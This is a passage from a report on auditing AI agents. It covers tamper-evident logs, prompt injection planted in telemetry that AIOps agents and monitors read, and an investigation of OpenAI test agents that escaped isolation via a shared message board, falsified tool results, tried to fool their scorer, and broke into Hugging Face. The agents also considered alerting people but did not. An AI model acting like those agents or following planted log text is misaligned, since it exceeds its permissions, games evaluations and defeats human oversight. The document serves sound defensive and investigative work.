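The nine detections in the hash-chain column also depended on a weak simulated attacker. Someone who edited an event and then recomputed all the later hashes, as in the invoice example, would have left a consistent chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate computer, notes that if a privileged user rewrites the whole log, only comparison with an external anchor can reveal it. The ten out of ten detections in the anchoring column are therefore the most important result for a log whose operator may be dishonest.

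Anchoring doesn't protect events until their batch closes. At one event per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill. If the furniture maker's agents carry out 200 runs in an eight-hour day, with three tool calls each, they produce only 600 events, and a batch takes 80 minutes to fill. During that time, an intruder could alter the logged payment of invoice 4471 without contradicting any published root. Batches of ten would reduce the wait to eight minutes.

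Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a secondary network built on Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. At the secondary network's rate, the furniture maker would pay about 14 cents a day to anchor events in batches of ten.

The recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain text log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The payment in the telemetry example took 1.34 seconds, about 28,000 times the recorder's median. Roughly one event in 100 took the recorder around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch, and the recorder then had to prepare and sign the transaction. These figures come from artificial events on one computer, though a small check with 38 events from real programming tasks showed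 a similar pattern.

The structured fields also made searches more precise. In one simulated attack, searching the plain log's text for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while searching the recorder's fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers chose both the incidents and the questions, so a real investigation may be harder.

### Recording what happens between tool calls

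The agent's payment may go wrong because of something that happened before any tool call. Suppose Okafor tells the agent at the start of the day, "Never pay a new account until I've phoned the supplier." After many emails, the conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, so the harness replaces the older part with a summary that leaves out Okafor's rule. The agent then pays invoice 4471. The Flight Recorder's event would show the payment but not that the summary had dropped the rule.

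In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia proposed in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the harness write a chained record whenever it transfers information. They identify eight kinds of transfer, including reading a web page, shortening a conversation, saving a note to memory, handing a task to another agent and undoing earlier work. When the harness shortens a conversation, for example, the record lists which of the user's rules survived. In an earlier study they cite, the methods tested kept only 17% of such rules on average.

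They tested their system on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Sound runs wrongly flagged, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
| Telemetry in the style of OpenTelemetry | 28 | 42 |
| Transfer records, simple checks only | 110 | 0 |
| Full transfer records | 118 | 0 |

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so the near-perfect score is somewhat circular. The low score for tool calls is more informative, because it shows how many kinds of fault a log of actions can miss even if nobody tampers with it.

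Shah and Kathrotia cite an overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but those figures come from the Flight Recorder and don't independently confirm it. Their own system took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer, and its records averaged 524 bytes. They estimate that a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records, not counting the stored text that the records refer to.

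A third design, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), proposes an internet standard for a common record format with twelve required fields, including the hash of the previous record. The current version, from August, is an individual's draft that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. It is separate from the September draft with seven minimum fields. One useful field shows whether the software wrote the record before or after the action. A record that an agent was refused permission to pay is better evidence if it existed before the payment could have happened, but whoever fills in the field could misstate the timing.

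| | Agent Flight Recorder | Transfer records | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | The harness | The agent at low trust levels; preferably a separate component at higher ones |
| Protection outside the operator's control | Roots on a public blockchain | None required | Optional timestamps from an outside service |
| Signatures | One per batch | Not part of the basic record | Optional, on each record |
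| Time per record | 48 microseconds | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds | About 2 milliseconds with a signature |
| Typical size | 512 bytes | 524 bytes | 500 to 800 bytes with compulsory fields only |

The designs also assume different opponents. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model excludes a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the store. The Flight Recorder is meant for disputes in which the operator may be a suspect. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own history, though the platform's operator still could.

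### Valid chains around false records

If an agent records the wrong payee from a forged invoice, a tamper-evident log preserves the error. It also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Zhao proves that no method can confirm from the agent's own log alone that every payment was approved. If the agent left out an unapproved payment, the log, hashes and signatures would be the same as if the payment had never happened.

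Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one payment that definitely took place and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. An auditor may therefore be able to show that one company broke its rule but not that another company kept it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the program that writes an agent's log falsifies it. They added a hash chain to the log kept by a programming agent's harness, then changed the harness to write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness calculated the hashes after falsifying the records.

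Readers didn't reliably notice false records either. Dai and colleagues altered copies of 115 ordinary records from several harnesses. One of the better AI models identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

The remedy was a second record outside the harness's control. One program logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another logged the processes that the harness started and the files it changed. Comparing the harness's records with these logs, in both directions, exposed all 28 false records. In a later test with a new model and rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

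It also found a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of its 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. Nothing in its records showed that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

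A second record needs to cover what the agent does as well as the messages the model receives. In one experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed test had passed and wrote the same false result in its own log. The log of messages also contained the false result, but the log of processes showed the true one in all 11 runs where the test had failed. The furniture maker's bank statement could provide the same check on payments.

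A second record also gives a thief another copy to steal, so Zhao's advice to keep only the fields needed for the check makes sense. For payments, the reference, account and amount would probably be enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest another option for future work: running the part that handles tool calls on secure hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make it harder, though not impossible, for an operator to bypass the recorder.

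### Hashes that outsiders can guess

All three designs use hashes to keep private content out of the log. People can still guess the data and check each guess against the hash, as with the eight-digit account number earlier. If an agent's output is always either "approved" or "refused", two guesses are enough. Sharif's statement that a hash of the full content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data" doesn't rule this out.

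One defence is a salt, a random value that the software adds to the content before hashing. If each entry has its own long salt and the company keeps the salts secret, guessing becomes infeasible. The company can give an auditor the salt for one entry without exposing the others. But if the salts are stored with the hashes, as they often are in password databases, a thief can include the right salt in each guess, and the salts only force the thief to attack each entry separately.

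Shah and Kathrotia recommend hashing the identifiers in their records with a keyed hash, which uses one secret key for many entries. Like the long-lasting pseudonyms in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the hashed identifiers let anyone with the log count how often the company pays each unnamed supplier. A thief who obtains the key can guess the contents of all the entries, including old ones, and so can an auditor who needs the key to check one entry.

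The timing of published roots can also reveal information, even though the roots themselves look random. The Flight Recorder publishes a root each time a batch fills up, and the other party to a dispute has to know which recorder belongs to which company. If the furniture maker's roots appear every 80 minutes in spring and every 40 minutes in autumn, a competitor can work out that the furniture maker's agents have become about twice as busy. Publishing at fixed times would hide this, but more events would then wait unprotected during busy periods.

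### Deleting from a log that isn't supposed to change

Any deletion from a hash chain looks like tampering, but a company may have good reason to delete personal data, and the person concerned may have a legal right to have it deleted. Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a tombstone, a note that a record existed and why the company deleted it. The tombstone keeps the old record's hash so that the next link in the chain can still be verified.

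This has two weaknesses. If the old hash had no secret salt, someone can still use it to test guesses about the deleted content. And because the next record refers to the old hash, the chain doesn't protect the wording of the tombstone. An operator could delete the record of an embarrassing payment, cite privacy as the reason, and later change the reason without breaking the chain. A signature from an independent recorder on each new tombstone would make that change harder.

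*aiAuthZ* is designed to allow deletion. Its chain covers a hash of the content but not the encrypted content, so the software can clear the encrypted content without breaking any link. The software then adds an entry recording the deletion, which the chain also protects.

The company can also destroy the encryption key and leave the unreadable content in place, which is useful when old copies exist in backups that are hard to edit. The Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. In a batch of 100 events, an operator can give an auditor the keys for three without exposing the other 97, but a court that obtains the batch key can read all 100.

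The same arrangement makes it hard to erase a single event. Destroying the event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. Destroying the batch key would also make the other 99 events unreadable, unless the company first saved their keys separately. Under the paper's formula, the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so the company would have to replace the master secret too. A separate random key for each event would avoid these problems, but the company would have many more keys to store and protect.

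Even after the key is destroyed, the hash of the content stays in the log, along with the tool's name and the time. Someone who knows everything about the payment except the account number could try every possible number until one matched the hash. Including a random salt in the encrypted content would prevent this, because destroying the key would make the salt unreadable too. The salt wouldn't help if an auditor or a thief already had a copy of the key or the decrypted text, or if a copy remained in a backup. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that destroying a key satisfies data protection law. Compliance may depend on whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

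## False entries planted in telemetry that an AI reads

Telemetry, like a tamper-evident log, can preserve false entries, because software often records text that strangers send it. This is more dangerous when an AI reads that text and acts on it, as Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. The paper studies AI for IT operations (AIOps), in which agents read logs and measurements to diagnose and repair faults in computer systems.

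### How a stranger's text gets into a log

An outsider can plant text in a log by causing errors on a public website. When a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, or tries to follow a user who never registered, the software records an error along with the address or username in the request, because an engineer may need it to find the fault. The visitor chooses that text and needs no password or direct access to the log. Errors are the most reliable way to plant text because well-designed software records them in detail. On a test social network, an automated tool built by Pasquini and colleagues sent 120 requests, which produced 29 records containing its text. A burst of errors can also trigger the alert that activates the agent.

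A language model receives its task and the log as one sequence of tokens. Tags can mark where the log begins and ends, but the model has only learned to follow these boundaries, and nothing guarantees that it will. A sentence in a username field can therefore influence the model much as a sentence in its instructions would.

The agent also has some reason to trust the logs, since most of a log line comes from the company's own software and the agent's job is to find an explanation there. Pasquini and colleagues exploited this by planting a plausible cause for the errors along with a harmful fix. The agent could finish its task quickly by accepting both.

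### Results of 180 trials

The researchers attacked three test applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They tested two agent designs, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each attack tried to get the agent to make one of three harmful repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controls, returning to a version with known security flaws, or weakening the security settings. They tried each of the 36 combinations five times and counted an attack as successful when the agent's repair matched the attacker's.

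The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average. The rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the booking service, where outsiders could plant text only in web addresses, and URL encoding garbled the text. GPT-4o accepted the false repair in 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 84%. Newer models may accept it even less often.

A person who reviewed the repair beforehand might have stopped it. But the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which would make it more convincing.

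Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never worked, even in the set-up that was easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. But two existing detectors missed every planted false diagnosis, and a third caught 15%. So a model has to doubt technical claims that happen to solve its problem, as well as refuse orders that it finds in a log.

### What this means for AI monitors

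According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. If the monitored agent handles invoices, the monitor also reads whatever that agent quoted from emails and invoices, so a supplier or a fraudster can pass false text to the monitor through the agent. A deceived repair agent does something visible, such as installing software, but a deceived monitor may simply raise no alarm, as it would if nothing were wrong.

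The agent itself may also deceive its overseers. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Rein (2026) recommends that overseers who treat AI systems as potential adversaries regard the systems' transcripts as "untrusted input".

The records of invoice 4471 could mislead a monitor in three ways, and signatures and hash chains help with only one of them.

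| Failure | Example | What signatures and hash chains do |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine entry has false content | The log accurately records the account number from a forged invoice | Preserve the false number |
| An entry names the wrong source | Text from an email appears in the log as an approval from the finance department | Expose a forger who lacks the department's key, or anyone who changes the source later, but not software that recorded the wrong source to begin with |
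| An entry addresses the reader | A note on the invoice tries to influence the monitor's verdict | Preserve the note |

One entry can combine these failures. The diagnoses planted in the AIOps study were false and aimed at an AI reader. The entries were still genuine, because the software had received exactly that text, so a signature on them would have been valid.

### Fixed fields instead of free text

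Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent starts work, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through every input it can find in the application, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Any field that contains the marker can carry text from outsiders. A language model writes patterns that recognise such entries, and AIOpsShield uses them to replace the outsiders' text with a label such as "User#12" before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original text.

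The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 of these patterns. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. The defence looked for vulnerable inputs with the same software that the attack used, so this result is not very surprising. An attacker might still get through by finding an input that the software missed, or telemetry with no regular structure. The researchers recommend checking the patterns by hand.

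With no attack under way, the shield seemed to reduce the agent's performance only slightly, from 18 of 36 benchmark runs solved to 17. But 15 of the 36 runs involved tasks that the agent never solved, so they couldn't show a drop. Faults such as a wrong network port also don't depend on what users typed, so they don't test whether hiding that text makes diagnosis harder. If a shop's software failed only for customers with an apostrophe in their names, the shield would hide the character the agent needed to see to find the fault.

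For invoice 4471, a similar filter could give the monitor the amount, the order number and the result of the account check, but leave out the email. The monitor would then not see the supplier's supposed reason for changing banks, or any odd wording that might have revealed the fraud. Fixed fields can still contain false information, because a fraudulent account number can have the same format as a real one.

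### Labelling text by its source

In computer security, removing text written by outsiders can remove the evidence, because a break-in attempt often consists of that text. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested other defences in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They gave GPT-4o-mini invented logs of attacks, with text planted in the same entries, and asked it to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. Each condition included 120 malicious logs.

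The table shows how often the planted text succeeded. The last two columns cover the most effective attacks on labels (a false claim of authority) and on summaries (text that imitated the log's structure).

| Defence | Average of all attacks | False authority, labels | Imitated structure, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Tags marking fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
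| Tags and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Tags and fixed-form answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The averages look reassuring partly because they include two kinds of attack that rarely worked. Tags greatly reduced the effect of false authority on labels, but three-quarters of the attacks on summaries still succeeded. The keyword filter helped with summaries, though it can delete words that an investigator would want to see. Fixed-form answers limit the model to a few prepared responses, so a reviewer loses the model's explanation, and the model can still choose the wrong response.

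The manipulated summaries usually omitted or downplayed the attack and rarely called it harmless, so a check that looked only for the verdict "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. The study used one small model and no logs from a real company. Neither it nor the AIOps study tested a monitor reading another agent's trace, and the rates for such monitors could be quite different.

A source label also has to come from the software that fetched the text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of a check that relied on source information inside the tool's output. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this. The furniture maker's harness would then label the email about a change of bank as incoming email, even if the text of the email gave a different origin.

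Software can easily lose labels when it shortens or merges records. In another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how it could be used. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Summaries are harder to label. If one summary combines the supplier file with the email, the cautious choice is to mark all of it as untrusted, but then the overseer can't distinguish the company's data from a stranger's claim. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately. For invoice 4471, that could hide the discrepancy between the two account numbers, which appears only when the sources are compared. They also suggest tracking the source of each claim, which would keep the discrepancy visible but require more detailed records.

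Even perfect labels can lead an overseer to ignore a true message. If Northfield Timber's real accountant emailed to say that the company had not changed banks, the email would carry the same label as the fraudster's.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

With tags, the model still reads the planted text and has to avoid being misled by it. A stricter approach keeps the text from the model that makes the decision. Shah and Kathrotia describe FIDES, a system that hides sensitive tool outputs behind variables, which the model can refer to without reading their contents.

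Comparison facts such as the account check result in Xu and colleagues' benchmark do the same. Where the relevant facts appear in prose, a model could extract them and fixed rules could then decide whether to allow the payment. Planted text might still corrupt the extracted facts, because the model has to read it, but it couldn't change the rules.

The drawback, as in that benchmark, is that the overseer learns only what someone thought to ask for. A program that extracts the payee, amount and account number from an email won't report that the reply address belongs to a different company.

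### Checking against a second record

Filters and labels can't establish whether a claim is true. An independent second record can help, just as it can expose a falsified log. For example, an AIOps agent that finds an explanation in a log could test the server directly before changing any software. A second log that copied the same request wouldn't help, because it would contain the same planted text.

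The second record also has to be relevant to the claim being checked. The furniture maker's bank statement would confirm that £8,240 went to account 61847718, but not that the account belonged to Northfield. The supplier file would reveal the mismatch, and calling the phone number already in that file, rather than the one printed on the invoice, could settle which account was right.

An overseer who accepts only what two records confirm discards everything that appears in just one. For invoice 4471, that includes the agent's stated reason for using the new account. Comparing records also doesn't help if the agent acts through a channel that neither record covers. Shah and Kathrotia list such channels as an unsolved problem, along with attackers who flood the harness with events.

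### Showing records to human reviewers

Planted text can also interfere with the display a person uses to read the log. In an older kind of attack, control characters make one entry look like two or cut an entry short. A safe viewer shows these characters as visible symbols and doesn't run code or load images contained in a record. Pandey and Bhujang recommend treating raw fields this way by default, while still showing where each field came from. But a reviewer would then see a web page's code instead of the page as the agent saw it, and might not realise that a misleading button had filled half the screen.

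Some agents work from screenshots, which can contain instructions that a text filter misses. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only parts of the images or blacking out personal data, to save space and protect privacy. But a cropped image may leave out the pop-up that explains why the agent clicked where it did.

Long records are a further problem because few people can read them in full. *Transect*, a tool from the AI Security Institute, partly addresses this (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). It uses language models to label what an agent was doing at each stage of a run, and a reviewer can trace any label back to the original turns. The researchers demonstrated it on an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. The labelling models read the same untrusted text as any other monitor, so a reviewer should also open some turns at random, including ones with harmless labels.

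## Investigating the Hugging Face attack from the agents' own transcripts

Reading a few turns at random is a weak check when a case involves more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited outside researchers Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine a collection of that size. The researchers wanted to understand why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack mainly from text the agents had written.

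### The attack in brief

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

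About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. But when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it, as the forensic software company Elcomsoft notes. OpenAI supplied both answers five days later.

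### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, and their evidence improved each time.

| Visit | Records available | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; 1.2 million message-board entries, received late on the last day | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full set of entries | About 30% of the messages about the attack |
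| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the full set of entries | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, then supplied the transcripts of all the ExploitGym agents whose text mentioned the board's location.

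Using the larger set, the researchers traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a probable source. If 5% of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, a sample of 100 would contain at most one untraced message only about 4% of the time. This is good evidence that the set was nearly complete for the main board, but the check would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere.

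The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, which an ordinary audit log would include. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent checked a clock or received a dated reply. In about 139,000 tests of the method, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

No one could read all this text in six days, so the researchers gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched all the text for twelve types of behaviour, such as deceiving people or altering transcripts. The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers then read selected passages themselves.

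The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One analysis agent described an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them, although they noticed no lies. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but using one would probably have required OpenAI to let a competitor's model process its raw traces.

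### Why the agents attacked

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argued that reasoning traces can help investigators identify the causes of an incident. In this case, the agents downloaded private data sets, and their traces suggest that most of them wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Without the traces, the downloads look like an attempt to steal answers, which is how Elcomsoft described them.

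The analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

The traces also explain behaviour that would be baffling from a log of actions alone. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags and could have passed the test by submitting them. Instead, they spent days trying to tamper with the test and breaking into other systems. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

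Many agents knew they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A search found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none of them did. A log of actions could not show that they had considered it.

Some of these findings have better support than others, because the agents wrote much of the evidence themselves.

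| Finding | Evidence written by the agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agents shared a message board | Traces and messages | OpenAI's copy of the software store |
| Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Traces, tool calls and messages | Hugging Face's record of their actions |
| Most wanted to learn about the scorer | Traces and messages | None that shows motive directly |
| Agents knew the attack was out of scope | Traces | Task instructions that allowed only one weakness |
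| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Traces | None for plans that an agent never wrote down |

One reason to believe the traces is that the agents discussed their misconduct openly in them. They were keen to falsify their recorded actions, but a search found no agent planning to use its reasoning to fool the scorer. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The researchers suggest that OpenAI's effort to avoid training on traces may have made the agents less concerned about who read them. However, the search could find only plans that appeared in the text, so it would have missed an agent that left out a motive. A stated reason may also differ from the computation behind a decision.

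### Checking the transcripts for tampering

The agents had a strong reason to alter their transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in doing so, and the share was around half under looser search criteria. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained a falsified tool call. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

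The preparations for these tricks remained visible in the transcripts, and every falsified result the researchers found was an obvious, small test. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the results were already false when the software recorded them.

Rewriting earlier transcript entries would have been more serious. Some agents edited logs inside their own working environments, but a separate system produced the transcripts that the researchers read. The researchers found no successful change to an earlier entry. They also argued that agents could hardly have gone from crude tests to perfect concealment without leaving some intermediate attempts, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it relies on unreliable searches. The researchers' first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and a later one missed at least one known case.

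The transcripts also have accidental gaps because the agents' environments sometimes reset, erasing recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory. The researchers estimate that resets removed 3 to 4% of the activity after the agents found the board. One agent came across messages it had written but didn't remember sending.

OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction. They couldn't check the transcripts against the original data because they had no direct access to the systems where OpenAI stored it.

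### The message board as a second record

The board was useful because it existed outside the individual transcripts. Without it, the researchers couldn't have discovered that their first set of transcripts covered less than a third of the messages about the attack. The transcripts showed who had written each message, which the board alone couldn't establish because anyone could post under any name. The agents couldn't be sure who had written a message either. On 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents published keys and began signing messages, but at least one recipient acted on a signature without checking it.

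OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that hosted it, so they may have been able to change old messages. The researchers thought it unlikely that this had affected the record, but couldn't rule it out. On 6 July, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI had replaced the software store and erased the messages of an earlier board. The researchers saw only one transcript from before that date. If OpenAI had copied the earlier board first, the researchers could have studied how the agents had learned to cooperate.

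Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided the evaluation could continue. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have been reading the new board when the attack began two weeks later.

An overseer might have detected the new board without reading it. In its first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, when isolated agents should have posted none. A count of new entries could have triggered an alarm while exposing very little. Finding out what the agents were planning would have been harder. The first message was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, which meant roughly that the agent's task seemed impossible and it wanted suggestions.

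The board also influenced the agents that read it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active there during the attack joined in. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Other agents pressed those near the end of their runs to ruin their own chances in risky experiments. One of the agents being pressed reasoned, "We should obey collective."

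The influence occasionally worked the other way. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But both agents treated the board as the authority to consult. An AI monitor reading these messages would have been exposed to the same persuasion, especially if it was another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol.

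In its report on the incident, OpenAI says it plans to monitor reasoning traces more and improve its alerts. Such monitoring would reveal more than the agents' plans, because their transcripts and the board contained stolen passwords and private data from Hugging Face.

### What outside reviewers may read and publish

The table compares this investigation with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Some details of METR's assessment come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

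| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Over eleven weeks |
| Access | About 1,300 full transcripts, the board, and talks with nine researchers | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Company's right to redact | Non-public information, except the scope and terms | Any non-public information |
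| Main redactions | Some quantities, details of the main model's training, and many direct quotations from traces | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

According to the redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text mentions. The researchers' private report quoted over 100 passages from the traces. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Readers can therefore follow the argument, but they can't see the full context of a quotation.

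The Anthropic statement is equally candid but gives readers much less evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers know roughly what is missing, but can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.

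Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor would want to know exactly how AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR needed the same facts to estimate the acceleration, so the sensitive information was also the evidence, as with the account number on invoice 4471.

On-site access still let METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

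Preparing records for an outsider can also expose a company's own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude models had entered real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic noticed only while gathering files for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

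The right to publish matters as much as access. Anthropic could redact any part of the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or veto its publication. It made no redactions, but if it had used the veto, the public might never have learned that the review existed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a newer arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. For the November assessment, METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

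Readers still have to trust the choice of questions. The agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation its safeguards, its response to the incident and the way training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, although agents had used similar boards during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

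Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the role. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its public disagreement with Anthropic in November is evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism, but a company that invites reviewers voluntarily can stop inviting them.

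*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, unlike the rules an accountant can apply to a company's books. Even a fully independent reviewer would face this problem, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. They can't do that when they receive only METR's judgement.

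Reading records on the company's premises avoids creating another copy that could be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. But reviewers who read records on the premises can't return to the evidence whenever they need it. Wijk and colleagues added some episodes to their report after leaving OpenAI and had to warn readers that they couldn't confirm the details.

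### What an agent should know about its monitoring

A METR review in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. An agent that can read about such gaps may be able to use them, but it can't follow rules it hasn't been told about.

The furniture maker's agent should know that it may not pay a new account until someone has phoned the supplier, and that the company records its actions. It should also know how to report a problem. In July, one agent that noticed the security breach wrote, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI hadn't given it an address for reports, which can't have helped, though it might have stayed silent even with one.

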